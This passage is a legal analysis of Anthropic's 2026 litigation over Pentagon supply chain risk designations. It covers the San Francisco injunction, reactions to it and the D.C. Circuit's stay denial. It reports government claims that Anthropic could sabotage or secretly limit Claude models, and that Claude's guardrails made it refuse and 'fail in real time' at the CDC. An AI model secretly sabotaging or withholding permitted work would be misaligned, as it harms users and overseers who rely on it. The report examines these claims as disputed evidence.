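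The government could fairly answer that it allowed six months because Claude was hard to replace, not because officials thought it was safe, but that would not explain why they could not hear from Anthropic first. A week or two of notice would have added little danger when Claude was going to stay for months. The Pentagon did not need surprise either, since Hegseth had threatened the designation and announced it days before he signed it.

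The government also pointed out that Section 3252 does not provide for an advance hearing and lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can often designate a supplier without warning, for example in an emergency or when the supplier is a foreign company with no right to due process. But the government must obey the Constitution even when it follows a statute, and Anthropic was an American company with a large federal business. The government offered no evidence that secrecy had prevented it from giving notice. It had put all its evidence on the public docket except one vendor's report, which it asked to seal for the vendor's commercial reasons.

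This part of the ruling protected Anthropic less than the speech ruling did, because the Pentagon could fix the violation by giving the company notice and a chance to respond, then designating it again. It was also open to dispute, and the Washington appeals court later rejected Anthropic's due process claim against the Section 4713 designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* entry on the lawsuit.

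### Whether an open critic can be an "adversary"

Lin did not rule on Anthropic's argument that it was not an "adversary" under Section 3252. She assumed that a domestic company could be one and asked whether anything Anthropic had done met the rest of the definition, which requires a risk of sabotage or other subversion.

Lin decided that it probably had not. She read the definition as covering hidden attacks and hacks, and found support in the Senate committee's original concern about malicious code. A supplier does not sabotage a computer system by telling the buyer which uses the contract forbids. At the hearing, Hamilton had said that Anthropic destroyed the Pentagon's trust by raising concerns about lawful uses and refusing the "all lawful uses" term. Lin took this to mean that any supplier who questions the Pentagon or pushes back becomes its adversary, a position she called "deeply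 troubling".

Her reading of the text is open to some doubt. The word "covert" is not in the definition, and the statute is about what a supplier might do in the future. A company could argue openly with the Pentagon one month and secretly damage its systems the next, so Anthropic's openness about the two limits does not prove that it was harmless.

Lin's better answer was that the Pentagon never explained why it expected Anthropic to go from months of cordial talks to sabotage. The company's firmness about contract terms did not by itself suggest that it would.

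She also worried about how many companies the government's reading would cover. Most technology suppliers could hide something harmful in an update. If that ability and some stubbornness were enough, the Pentagon could use Section 3252 against almost any of them and avoid the protections that contractors normally have against debarment. Fluet concludes that the government must show a real risk of sabotage, and cannot use the statute against a supplier merely because it is difficult to negotiate with.

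That conclusion holds only for Section 3252. According to CCIA, one of the trade associations that had supported Anthropic, the September ruling in Washington widened what can count as a supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

### What Anthropic can do to Claude after delivery

The government's sabotage theory depended heavily on what Anthropic could physically do. In its 17 March brief, the government objected to giving the company "continued access" to the Pentagon's "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* (2026). It also repeated the Michael memo's warning about wartime interference, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

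Ramasamy's testimony that Anthropic had no such access was based on how the Pentagon runs Claude. A defense contractor hosts the finished model on classified cloud systems that are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Ramasamy swore that Anthropic had never been able to disable Claude there.

He explained updates by comparing Anthropic to a restaurant chef. Once a cake is on the diner's table, the chef cannot change it, and even a small correction means baking another. The cloud provider and the Pentagon's security reviewers inspect each new version of Claude, and the old one stays in use until the customer is satisfied with the new one. The Pentagon tested Claude's updates extensively before deploying them in June and November 2025.

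Michael's evidence was less specific. He testified that Anthropic had an "unusual degree of control" over Claude because it kept updating the model and had "full control over the weights", the numbers that determine how a model responds. He thought this gave the company the means and opportunity to introduce vulnerabilities. He also said language models "drift" and need constant tuning, and that the risks were the same when Anthropic worked as a subcontractor.

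Anthropic controls the weights while it is training a model, but that does not mean it can access the copy on a classified server, and Michael did not testify that it could. He filed his second declaration on the day of the hearing, after reading Ramasamy's account, but did not answer the central points. Hamilton could not answer them at the hearing either.

The claim about drift fails for the same reason, since Anthropic cannot introduce data into a model it cannot reach. A fixed model can become outdated as the world changes, which gives the Pentagon a reason to want a newer version, but this does not involve Anthropic altering the old one.

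The remaining concern was the updates themselves. Hamilton argued that the Pentagon would need them and that each would give Anthropic a chance to commit sabotage. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reports that when Lin asked whether the Pentagon had to accept an update, Hamilton avoided the question. According to Ramasamy's evidence, it could refuse. Refusing would have conflicted with Hegseth's goal of giving the military new models within 30 days of their public release. But the Pentagon could have tested updates for longer, or gone without them while it looked for another supplier.

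Sabotage before delivery remained possible, but Lin treated it as a general risk of AI that could not by itself justify designating one company.

The government argued in its filing that Anthropic's foreign employees were a security risk. Other AI companies also employ foreigners, but the government said that their leaders' assurances and "consistently responsible and trustworthy behavior" reduced the risk. Ramasamy replied that the concern was not unique to Anthropic and that the company took extensive precautions. Lin did not mention the argument in her order.

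The government was right that two suppliers with the same technical abilities can pose different risks, because one may have a motive to do harm. But its evidence of Anthropic's motive was still the contract talks and press statements. Anthropic had no way to interfere after delivery, so the case for singling it out rested almost entirely on distrust.

Ramasamy worked for Anthropic, and nobody had cross-examined him, a point Michael made online about the company's witnesses in general. But the Pentagon could easily have contradicted him if he was wrong, because it and its contractors ran the systems. A single example of Anthropic accessing one of them would have seriously weakened his testimony.

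Lin first found that nothing in the administrative record supported the claim of access except Michael's assertion. She then cited Ramasamy's evidence in case she was allowed to consider material from outside that record. In August, with a fuller record, she ruled that she could consider such material.

The judge saw Anthropic's insistence on the two limits as further evidence that it had no hidden control. The company had fought for contract terms because it could not stop the Pentagon from misusing Claude after delivery. Anthropic repeated in an April filing in Washington that it had no "kill switch" and no view of the deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Washington appeals court later gave more weight to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery.

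### The procedural steps

Even if Anthropic had met the definition, Hegseth still had to complete the internal checks that replace a contractor's usual hearing.

| Required step | What the Pentagon did | Lin's preliminary view |
|---|---|---|
| Consult procurement or other relevant officials | Two senior officials wrote that they had done so | She raised no objection |
| Determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Hegseth signed a document stating both conclusions | He probably never made a reasoned decision about less intrusive measures |
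| Notify Congress and discuss the less intrusive measures considered | Hegseth sent six identical letters without that discussion | The letters did not meet the requirement |
| Obtain a joint recommendation based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Two officials made a recommendation, but Michael wrote the assessment | This probably broke the Pentagon's own regulations |

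In his determination, his letter to Anthropic and all six letters to congressional committees, Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable. Neither he nor anyone else named such a measure in the record and explained why it would not work. The government conceded at the hearing that the letters to Congress lacked the required discussion.

*Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reports that the government's lawyers suggested at the hearing that this omission harmed only Congress. Lin used the letters as evidence of what Hegseth had done, so her reasoning did not depend on whether Anthropic could complain on behalf of Congress. If he had considered other measures, he would have had something to write in the letters, and the law required him to write it. She inferred that he had only repeated the words of the statute.

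Hamilton did offer one practical reason at the hearing, which was that the Pentagon should not have to check its contracts one by one to make sure that Claude would not infect its systems. That might be a reasonable objection to one alternative. But officials have to defend a decision with the reasons they had when they made it, and Hegseth had not given this one.

The missing intelligence assessment mattered because an intelligence official who had taken no part in the contract talks could have checked whether Anthropic was dangerous. Michael, who made the judgment instead, had been the Pentagon's lead negotiator and had failed to persuade the company. He testified that his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI after reorganizations in 2025 because it had the expertise. Lin noted that Michael did not say the intelligence under secretary was unavailable or that the Pentagon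 had amended its regulations.

This defect is the easiest to repair. Congress removed the intelligence assessment requirement from Section 3252 in December 2024, so the Pentagon could have changed its own rule to match. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures is in the statute, so the Pentagon could not remove it.

Hegseth's post of 27 February was harder to defend than his letter, because he had completed none of these steps when he published it. The government conceded that the boycott had no legal basis, but argued that the court could not review the post because it was not a "final" agency action.

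Lin rejected this because Hegseth had called the decision final, had given it immediate effect and had not withdrawn the boycott when he signed the designation. She also cited the law firms' warnings to contractors. Her answer was sensible, because otherwise an official could frighten people into obeying an order he had no power to issue and then escape review because he lacked that power.

### A decision that came before its reasons

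Lin also found that the designation and the boycott were probably arbitrary and capricious. Much of this followed from her earlier findings that no evidence supported the claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, and that Hegseth had apparently ignored the alternatives Congress told him to consider.

Lin's remaining reason was pretext, meaning that the stated reasons for the designation were not the real ones. Hegseth ordered the designation on 27 February, but the Pentagon produced nearly all the documents supporting it on 2 and 3 March. The one exception was a vendor's preliminary report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth had threatened the designation. Lin found that the report did not support the risks he later cited.

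The sequence of dates alone does not prove that the reasons were false, because an official who believes there is a serious danger may reasonably decide first and finish the paperwork a few days later. The sequence is more suspicious here because Hegseth had already called his decision final, so his staff had no real opportunity to reach another conclusion. Lin also cited Michael's "very close" email and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act.

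Her pretext finding, like her First Amendment ruling, depends on what really motivated the government. The procedural findings are more independent of the First Amendment ruling, because a judge who believed Michael's account of his motives could still find that Hegseth had failed to consider less intrusive measures.

### Trump's order and the agencies that followed it

Lin found that Hegseth had probably acted outside his legal authority, but she did not decide whether Trump had exceeded his powers under the Constitution and federal statutes. She wrote that the claim against Trump raised "novel issues" that she did not need to reach, because Anthropic was already likely to win against his order on free speech and due process grounds. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* therefore slightly overstates the result when it reports that she found for Anthropic on all of its theories.

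Lin's March order does not settle whether a future president could lawfully order every agency to drop a supplier after giving it a chance to respond, and without insulting it or mentioning anything it had said.

The judge could still stop the officials carrying out Trump's order. Immediately after the hearing, she let Anthropic file evidence about the 17 agencies it had sued and gave the government 24 hours to respond. Anthropic showed that each agency used Claude, had said it would stop using it, or helped other agencies get access to it. That was enough for an injunction against all 17, because Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Claude.

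In a separate *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin barred the agencies from applying Trump's order and from enforcing anything they had done in response to it. She did not include the Executive Office of the President because Anthropic had no evidence that the office had carried out the order, but the office still could not help the other agencies evade the injunction.

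The government argued that disputes over canceled contracts belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. Lin replied that Anthropic was challenging the policies behind the cancellations and was not asking her to restore any particular contract. For the same reason, she did not think a later lawsuit for breach of contract could compensate the company for its losses.

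Those losses and the continuing violation of its constitutional rights helped Anthropic show irreparable harm. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited three deals, together worth more than $180 million, that had collapsed near completion. Three customers that were government contractors had also ended their contracts with Anthropic or received government instructions to do so. The government warned that an untrustworthy company might sabotage a model in a national security system. Judge Lin gave this warning no weight against an injunction, because the Pentagon would remain free to stop using Claude.

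## What the injunction ordered and how people responded

To grant the injunction, Lin had to find that Anthropic had a strong case, that it would suffer harm a later payment could not repair, and that an order would serve the public. She covered the last two points in about three of her opinion's 43 pages, relying largely on what she had already decided about the Constitution.

### Harm to Anthropic and to the public

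A continuing violation of constitutional rights counts as irreparable harm, so Lin's finding that the government was probably retaliating largely settled that question for the free speech claim. Anthropic had to show only that the measures would deter an ordinary speaker, not that they had silenced Anthropic itself, which they plainly had not. The Washington appeals court was less favourable to Anthropic on 8 April, noting that the company had not shown any chilling of its speech during the lawsuit, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026).

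The due process harm was more tangible. Anthropic was losing government work and control over its reputation, and it still had not had a chance to contest Trump's ban. Besides the collapsed deals, Lin cited potential partners who demanded the right to end a contract unilaterally, and customers who asked to shorten or reduce theirs, some of whom mentioned the government's measures.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, projected that the company could lose from hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, depending on how broadly customers interpreted the measures. Much of the damage therefore came from uncertainty. The government did not contest that Anthropic would be unable to recover the money from it, so Lin treated the financial loss as probably irreparable too.

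Judges do not usually forbid something that nobody intends to do, and the government had disowned the boycott. Lin decided that the danger was still immediate enough to justify an order against it, because the government refused to accept one.

On the public interest, the government argued that the public suffers when officials cannot carry out the laws Congress passed. Lin answered that the public has just as strong an interest in officials obeying those laws. Quoting an earlier case, she wrote that the government "cannot suffer harm from an injunction that merely ends an unlawful practice".

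That reasoning is somewhat circular at this stage of a lawsuit, when the judge has found only that the practice is *probably* unlawful. Lin was following precedent, but the circularity means her findings on harm and the public interest would be much weaker if a higher court disagreed with her about the Constitution.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California had some support for its injunction that did not depend on the constitutional claims. It cited the small developers' brief on the cost of sudden, confusing rule changes, and the AI company employees' warning about professional debate. The most useful brief on this point came from former military leaders, who warned that the measures would "materially detract from military readiness and operational safety".

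### The terms of the three-page order

Lin set out her commands in a separate order, in which she imposed the same three prohibitions on two groups. The 17 agencies that Anthropic had sued could no longer:

- implement, apply or enforce Trump's federal ban, or any action an agency had taken in response to it;
- issue or maintain any guidance, directive, communication or instruction to staff or contractors that carried out the ban;
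- do anything else to further its purposes.

Lin's second prohibition barred "maintaining" as well as "issuing", so agencies had to withdraw instructions they had already sent. The word "communication" also covers informal messages, such as the State Department's internal instructions to drop Anthropic.

Trump had addressed every federal agency, but Lin's order applied only to those Anthropic had sued and to any others acting together with them. The Departments of Agriculture and Transportation, for example, were not defendants.

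The same three prohibitions applied to the Pentagon and Hegseth, covering Hegseth's post of 27 February, including the contractor boycott, and the Section 3252 designation. Lin also suspended the post and the designation under Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency's action while reviewing it. The injunction barred officials from acting on Hegseth's measures, and the suspension left the measures themselves without effect. She did not suspend Trump's ban under Section 705, presumably because the act covers agencies and not the president.

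The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said its order "restores the status quo". Every defendant could still take any lawful action that had been open to it on 27 February, before the two posts. For example, Lin said, the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other AI suppliers, provided it followed the applicable regulations, statutes and constitutional rules.

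This made the order reasonable but also hard to police, because an outsider might not be able to tell why an agency had canceled its Claude subscription. An agency that canceled because another model was cheaper would comply with the order, but it would be in contempt of court if it canceled because Trump had told it to.

Lin required the government to file a status report by 6 April describing what it had done to comply with the injunction and certifying that it was complying.

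Anthropic had to post a $100 bond by the same date. A bond protects a defendant against losses if an injunction turns out to have been wrong. The government had asked for one, arguing that it might have to spend money on "unneeded and unwanted uses" of Claude. Lin set a nominal amount, saying that she was not making anyone buy Claude and that the government had shown no other cost.

She delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay. Anthropic did not object. The order took effect on 2 April, as the law firm Kilpatrick notes in *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*.

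### What changed in April

The most visible change came at the General Services Administration (GSA), which withdrew its February announcement on 3 April and restored Anthropic to its earlier position. GSA had removed the company from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can buy from. It promised to make Claude available again through the catalog, in its services for others and in its own chat tool.

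The Energy Department posted Lin's order on its website.

The government filed its status report on 6 April. *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026), an article for the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, gives the fullest public summary. The government reported that it had sent the injunction to all the agencies, told staff to stop carrying out the blocked measures and rescinded earlier guidance. It also reported that it had restored access to Anthropic's products and directed contractors to reinstate them. Lin accepted in August that the government had been complying.

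The Pentagon complied in a narrower sense. It issued a memorandum to senior leaders on 2 April, and the government told Lin that it would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). The memorandum may be the second removal memorandum that Davies issued that day.

Davies's second memorandum changed little for Pentagon offices that had received both. They still had to remove Claude but had a few more weeks to do so. Lin's order allowed the removal if the Pentagon was simply choosing another supplier. The Section 4713 designation, which she had no power to review, gave the Pentagon a separate legal basis for it.

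| | Before the injunction | From 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 other agencies Anthropic had sued | Trump had ordered them to stop using Claude | They could use Claude again |
| Pentagon offices | They had to remove Claude within 180 days | They still had to remove it, by 29 September |
| Contractors' work for the Pentagon | Both designations restricted the use of Claude | The Section 4713 designation still did |
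| Contractors' other business | Hegseth's post prohibited any dealings with Anthropic, although government lawyers had disowned the ban | Lin's order prevented the Pentagon from enforcing the post |

The injunction gave contractors time more than certainty. CIO's *Anthropic wins reprieve against US DoD ban* (2026) describes the ruling as a chance for them to find out where their supply chains depended on Claude. The government also said it would not drop contractors for unrelated dealings with Anthropic, which Kilpatrick called "a critical concession". Together, the concession and the injunction removed most of the legal danger for companies that used Claude only in their commercial business.

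A company with Pentagon contracts was in a more awkward position. The government said the Section 3252 designation had not stopped it from using Claude to write military software, but Wiley notes that the Pentagon could still forbid this under some other authority. *US court refuses to stay Pentagon's 'supply-chain risk' blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that a supplier "does not have a single legal status anymore". He added that companies often cannot easily reverse the technical choices they make while waiting for the courts.

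Some parts of the government soon went further than restoring old access. On 7 April Anthropic announced a project to use its new model, Mythos, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic had already briefed officials at several agencies, and on 17 April Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around this time. The injunction made such cooperation legally easier but did not require it, so the agencies presumably wanted what Mythos could do.

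### Reactions from the two sides and from lawyers

Anthropic's response was brief and conciliatory. A spokesperson thanked the court for acting quickly and told the Washington Examiner that the company's focus "remains on working productively with the government" (*Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*, 2026). This matched the company's position throughout the dispute, and it made sense because Anthropic still hoped to sell to the government.

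Michael responded on X within hours. He wrote that Lin's order contained "dozens of factual errors" and objected that she had ruled during a time of conflict. He also wrote that the supply chain risk designation was "in full force and effect" under Section 4713, which he said was outside her jurisdiction. A Pentagon spokesperson pointed to these posts when Breaking Defense asked for comment for *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*.

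Michael did not list the errors. Lin seems to have misdated Davies's first memorandum by a day, and she overstated how much his memo relied on Anthropic's publicity. Neither error would have changed the result. Michael had not answered Anthropic's testimony on the central facts.

His point about Section 4713 was much stronger. Charlie Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Breaking Defense that some lawyers thought the injunction did not affect the second designation, which would have left Anthropic in practice in "a pretty similar position" to the day before the ruling. But Bullock thought the order could also be read as blocking it.

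The injunction's wording gives that broader reading some support. Lin barred the Pentagon from doing anything to further the purposes of Hegseth's post, in which he ordered it to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Both the Section 3252 letter and the Section 4713 letter carried out that order. But Congress gave only the Washington court power to review the Section 4713 designation, and Lin noted in her opinion that Anthropic was challenging it separately. She probably didn't mean to block it through a general phrase without discussing whether she could. The Pentagon acted on the narrower reading, and the Washington court treated the designation as still in force.

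Even so, the comparison with the day before the ruling was too gloomy, though it was roughly right about the Pentagon's own purchases. The injunction addressed the two sources of Anthropic's largest feared losses, which were customers frightened by the label and the boycott, and civilian agencies that had dropped Claude on Trump's instruction.

The libertarian magazine Reason welcomed the ruling in *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It argued that officials did not really consider Anthropic a supply chain risk, because the Pentagon was still using Claude. According to a Washington Post report cited by the Washington Examiner, Claude worked through Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to help US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of strikes on Iran.

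Commanders seem very unlikely to choose targets with software they expect to work against them. But the lack of a ready replacement may partly explain both this use and the six-month phase-out.

Procurement lawyers were cautious about what the ruling meant for other companies. Mayrell called it an important early victory for AI companies that speak publicly about safety, but stressed that it was provisional and depended on the facts of the case. A foreign supplier, or a company that keeps government data on systems it controls, might fare worse. He advised AI companies to document their dealings with the government, raise concerns early and avoid adding technical guardrails that the customer has not approved.

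Mayrell also noted that the General Services Administration was moving toward a standard contract clause requiring AI suppliers to permit "all lawful uses". Lin's order did not stop this. It protected Anthropic from punishment for publicly defending the two limits, but any agency could still refuse to buy a model that came with those limits.

### The objection that a judge was managing a war

The most serious criticism concerned Lin's role as a judge. The United States had been at war with Iran for almost a month, and the military was using Claude in the fighting. At the hearing, Hamilton had warned that Anthropic might go beyond objecting and "manipulate the software" so that it would not work as the military expected. If he was right, soldiers would suffer for a judge's mistake. Judges have no special knowledge of military technology and do not answer to voters for losing a war, so they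 usually give the executive branch wide discretion over how it equips the armed forces.

The D.C. Circuit made this argument most sharply on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the second designation. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology.

Lin had anticipated the objection by expressly leaving the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. A general who feared sabotage could have it switched off that afternoon without asking her. On this account, she left military procurement to the Pentagon and blocked only government actions that went beyond it.

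This is a complete answer on the federal ban and the boycott. It makes no difference to a war or to the troops whether the National Endowment for the Arts uses Claude, or whether a missile maker's marketing department subscribes to it.

The answer is less complete for the Section 3252 designation. Claude often reaches the military inside other companies' products, and the designation let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor from all its national security systems at once. With the designation suspended, the Pentagon had to negotiate or impose ordinary contract terms one contract at a time, which was slower, and delay matters in wartime. A court that takes away a faster tool interferes with procurement to some extent, even if it leaves the final choice to the Pentagon.

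However, the interference was small in practice. The Section 4713 designation still let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contractors' work. The Pentagon had also already given contractors 180 days to stop using Claude, so it is difficult to argue that the court order created an unacceptable delay.

### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

The Justice Department filed its notice of appeal on 2 April, the day the injunction took effect, as Tillman (2026) reported in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*. The case went to the Ninth Circuit as No. 26-2011. The court gave the government until 30 April to file its arguments, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and Anthropic until 28 May to reply.

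The government never asked for an emergency stay, although it had requested the seven-day delay so that it could seek one. A request would have had some chance, since Ninth Circuit judges had ruled for Trump in the unions' retaliation case five weeks earlier. Sean Timmons, a former military lawyer interviewed by Breaking Defense, had doubted that the court would be inclined to help the government.

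The Pentagon most likely did not seek a stay because the second designation already gave it most of what it wanted. Whatever the reason, that decision fits poorly with Michael's complaint about a ruling in a time of conflict. If the injunction had been endangering troops, the government would have had good reason to ask a higher court to suspend it immediately.

On 22 April the government asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the Washington court decided its case. It argued that the Washington ruling might narrow the issues or make the appeal unnecessary, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). Anthropic agreed to the pause. The Ninth Circuit granted it on 27 April, on condition that the government file a motion about the next step within 21 days of the end of the Washington case, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic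 PBC v. U.S. Department of War* records.

The pause suited both sides. Anthropic kept its injunction, and the government avoided an early Ninth Circuit ruling while it defended the second designation in Washington, where the judges had already refused Anthropic's request for a stay. Because of the pause, no appeals court reviewed Lin's reasoning before she gave her final judgment in August.

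## The Washington appeals court leaves the second designation in force, April and May 2026

Lin's injunction left the Section 4713 designation in force because only the Washington appeals court could review it. Anthropic had asked that court for a stay on 11 March. On the night of 26 March, a few hours after Lin ruled, the company's lawyers sent the court her decision.

On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied Anthropic's motion to stay the designation in a four-page unsigned statement. President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. Unlike Lin, they ruled without first hearing oral argument, as the law firm Kilpatrick noted in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026).

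### One company's losses against a war

The test for a stay resembles the one Lin had applied, but the judges did not decide whether Anthropic would probably win. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". The judges had found almost no precedent on how broadly Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk, or on what kind of emergency lets an agency act before giving notice. They decided only that the balance of harms favored the Pentagon, not whether the designation was lawful.

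Because the Washington judges left the merits aside, they also saw the harm differently. Unlike Lin, they had not found a probable violation of the Constitution, and they described Anthropic's interests as mainly financial. In their view, a hearing before the designation would have been useful to the company only as a way to keep profitable contracts. They also thought the alleged retaliation was costing Anthropic only money, since the company was still speaking freely.

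The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose some money it could never recover, particularly if other agencies copied the Pentagon, but they doubted that the sum was large. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. He had also told his staff that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that its app was second in the App Store. The company's revenue figures support the judges' doubts. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion on 6 April, according to the Congressional Research Service, and its canceled Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. However, the research service did not know how many of Anthropic's business customers were government contractors.

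The judges called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That fairly describes what Anthropic still stood to lose after Lin blocked the boycott and the federal ban.

On the other side, the judges thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. They cited Hegseth's January demand for models without usage limits, the safeguards built into Claude, the Pentagon's reliance on updates and the recent disagreement over Claude's use in military operations. They also cited the collapse of the relationship, including Amodei's description of the Pentagon's statements as "just straight up lies".

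That last point is awkward because Anthropic was suing over what it believed was punishment for criticism, and the judges counted its chief executive's criticism in the Pentagon's favor. The words seem to come from Amodei's leaked message to staff, since the judges cited adjoining pages of the record for them and for his App Store remark.

Andrew McCarthy, a senior fellow at the National Review Institute, made another objection in National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. He argued that the case was about whether Hegseth could validly apply the label, not whether a court could make the military use Claude. He is right about the Pentagon's own purchases, but the judges had a better point about contractors, because a stay would have removed the Pentagon's last quick way to get Claude out of its suppliers' work.

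Anthropic did get the fast schedule it had asked for as an alternative. The judges agreed that it had raised "substantial challenges" and set oral argument for 19 May, less than six weeks away. They told both sides to answer three questions in their briefs:

- Did the court have jurisdiction? Congress had let it review "covered procurement actions", meaning the specific exclusions an agency may impose under Section 4713.
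- Had the government actually taken or ordered any such action against Anthropic?
- Could Anthropic affect how its models work, before or after it delivers them or their updates?

### Two claims of success

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post that Fox News (2026) published in full. He wrote that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". He also described the order as a "stay allowing the government to designate Anthropic". As McCarthy pointed out, the court had granted no stay. It had refused the one Anthropic sought, which left the designation in force.

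Anthropic's spokesperson told Fox News that the company was grateful for the quick schedule and confident that the courts would find both designations unlawful.

*Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the two courts had answered different questions about different statutes, and so had not contradicted each other on the law, but had given very different weight to national security. It also pointed out that when the Washington judges asked about Anthropic's control over its models, they were testing a factual premise that Lin had already rejected.

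### Who could use Claude in late April

For anyone deciding whether to use Claude, the two orders had to be read together.

| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency that Anthropic had sued | Using Claude, or replacing it for the agency's own reasons | Dropping Claude because of Trump's ban |
| The Pentagon | Using Claude during the phase-out, and moving to other suppliers | Enforcing the boycott or the Section 3252 designation |
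| Contractor working on a national security system | Using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon | Using Claude in the Pentagon work, once the phase-out ended |
| Contractor using Claude for unrelated work | Using Claude and doing other business with Anthropic | Nothing under either order |

Contractors on national security systems were in the least certain position. In March the government had described a ban on any use of Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, but the judges wrote only that contractors could not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on that work. An engineer at such a contractor who writes code with an ordinary Claude subscription might break the rule as the government described it but not as the judges did.

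Anthropic warned in its April brief that a Section 4713 designation could start the separate process for excluding a supplier from the whole government, including civilian agencies. The government had issued no such exclusion order as of April, according to Wiley.

On 17 April, the day Amodei met White House officials, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rescind the designation. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was becoming less dependent on Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon had reportedly agreed by 1 May to use xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini and models from six other companies on classified systems.

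### The government changes its main argument

In its brief of 22 April, Anthropic answered the court's technical question with Ramasamy's evidence that the company could not access a deployed model. On jurisdiction, it pointed out that Hegseth's letter had imposed "all" the exclusions that Section 4713 permits, "effective immediately". It also suggested limiting the designation to contracts that might involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, a less intrusive measure that Hegseth had not considered.

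The company also challenged Hegseth's use of the emergency procedure, which lets an agency depart from the normal steps only as far as the emergency requires. It argued, as it had in San Francisco, that the six-month phase-out proved there was no emergency.

In its brief of 6 May, the government argued that any procedural errors were harmless and that the judges should defer to Hegseth's "considered national-security judgment", according to Law&Crime's *'I see no evidence'*. It no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and instead said Hegseth's "true concern" was that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model that the Pentagon's tests would miss.

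Anthropic replied on 13 May that the Pentagon had "abandoned" part of its case, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*. The company called the result "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification". That description was a little unfair, because Michael had warned in his original memo that someone could tamper with a model during training. But he had also warned of interference during a military operation, and the government was no longer defending that claim.

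### The argument of 19 May

The D.C. Circuit gave each side 15 minutes, with Kelly Dunbar arguing for Anthropic and Sharon Swingle of the Justice Department for the Pentagon. No court had interpreted Section 4713 before, and Rao doubted that the judges could decide the main dispute. According to MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Judges Appear Split on Anthropic Case*, she said that "this court can't review designation decisions", only later actions that block a company's products. Under that reading, the government could label a company and damage its reputation before any judge could review the label. Anthropic argued in its brief that the exclusions had begun at the same time as the designation.

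Henderson was the only judge who openly sided with Anthropic. She thought that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the definition required a bad actor, and she could find no evidence of one. She called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". Dunbar agreed with her about the evidence but did not rely on her reading of the statute. He said that even if the statute covered reckless behavior that created a risk of sabotage, Hegseth had not accused Anthropic of that.

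Katsas was more interested in what Anthropic openly does to its models, and told Dunbar to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time". He thought it was "great" that Anthropic trains Claude not to help make nuclear weapons, but he also thought such limits meant the model might not work as the government wanted. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". In her view, Hegseth's general point about risk was that the Pentagon could not be sure what a company it distrusted had put into the model.

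Swingle also argued that the danger had already appeared. She said Claude's guardrails had caused it "to fail in real time" and that the government had not known until it happened, according to AFP's *US judges grill Pentagon over blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A failure like that in combat could cost lives, but it is less clear that it would be sabotage, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had not involved Claude Gov.

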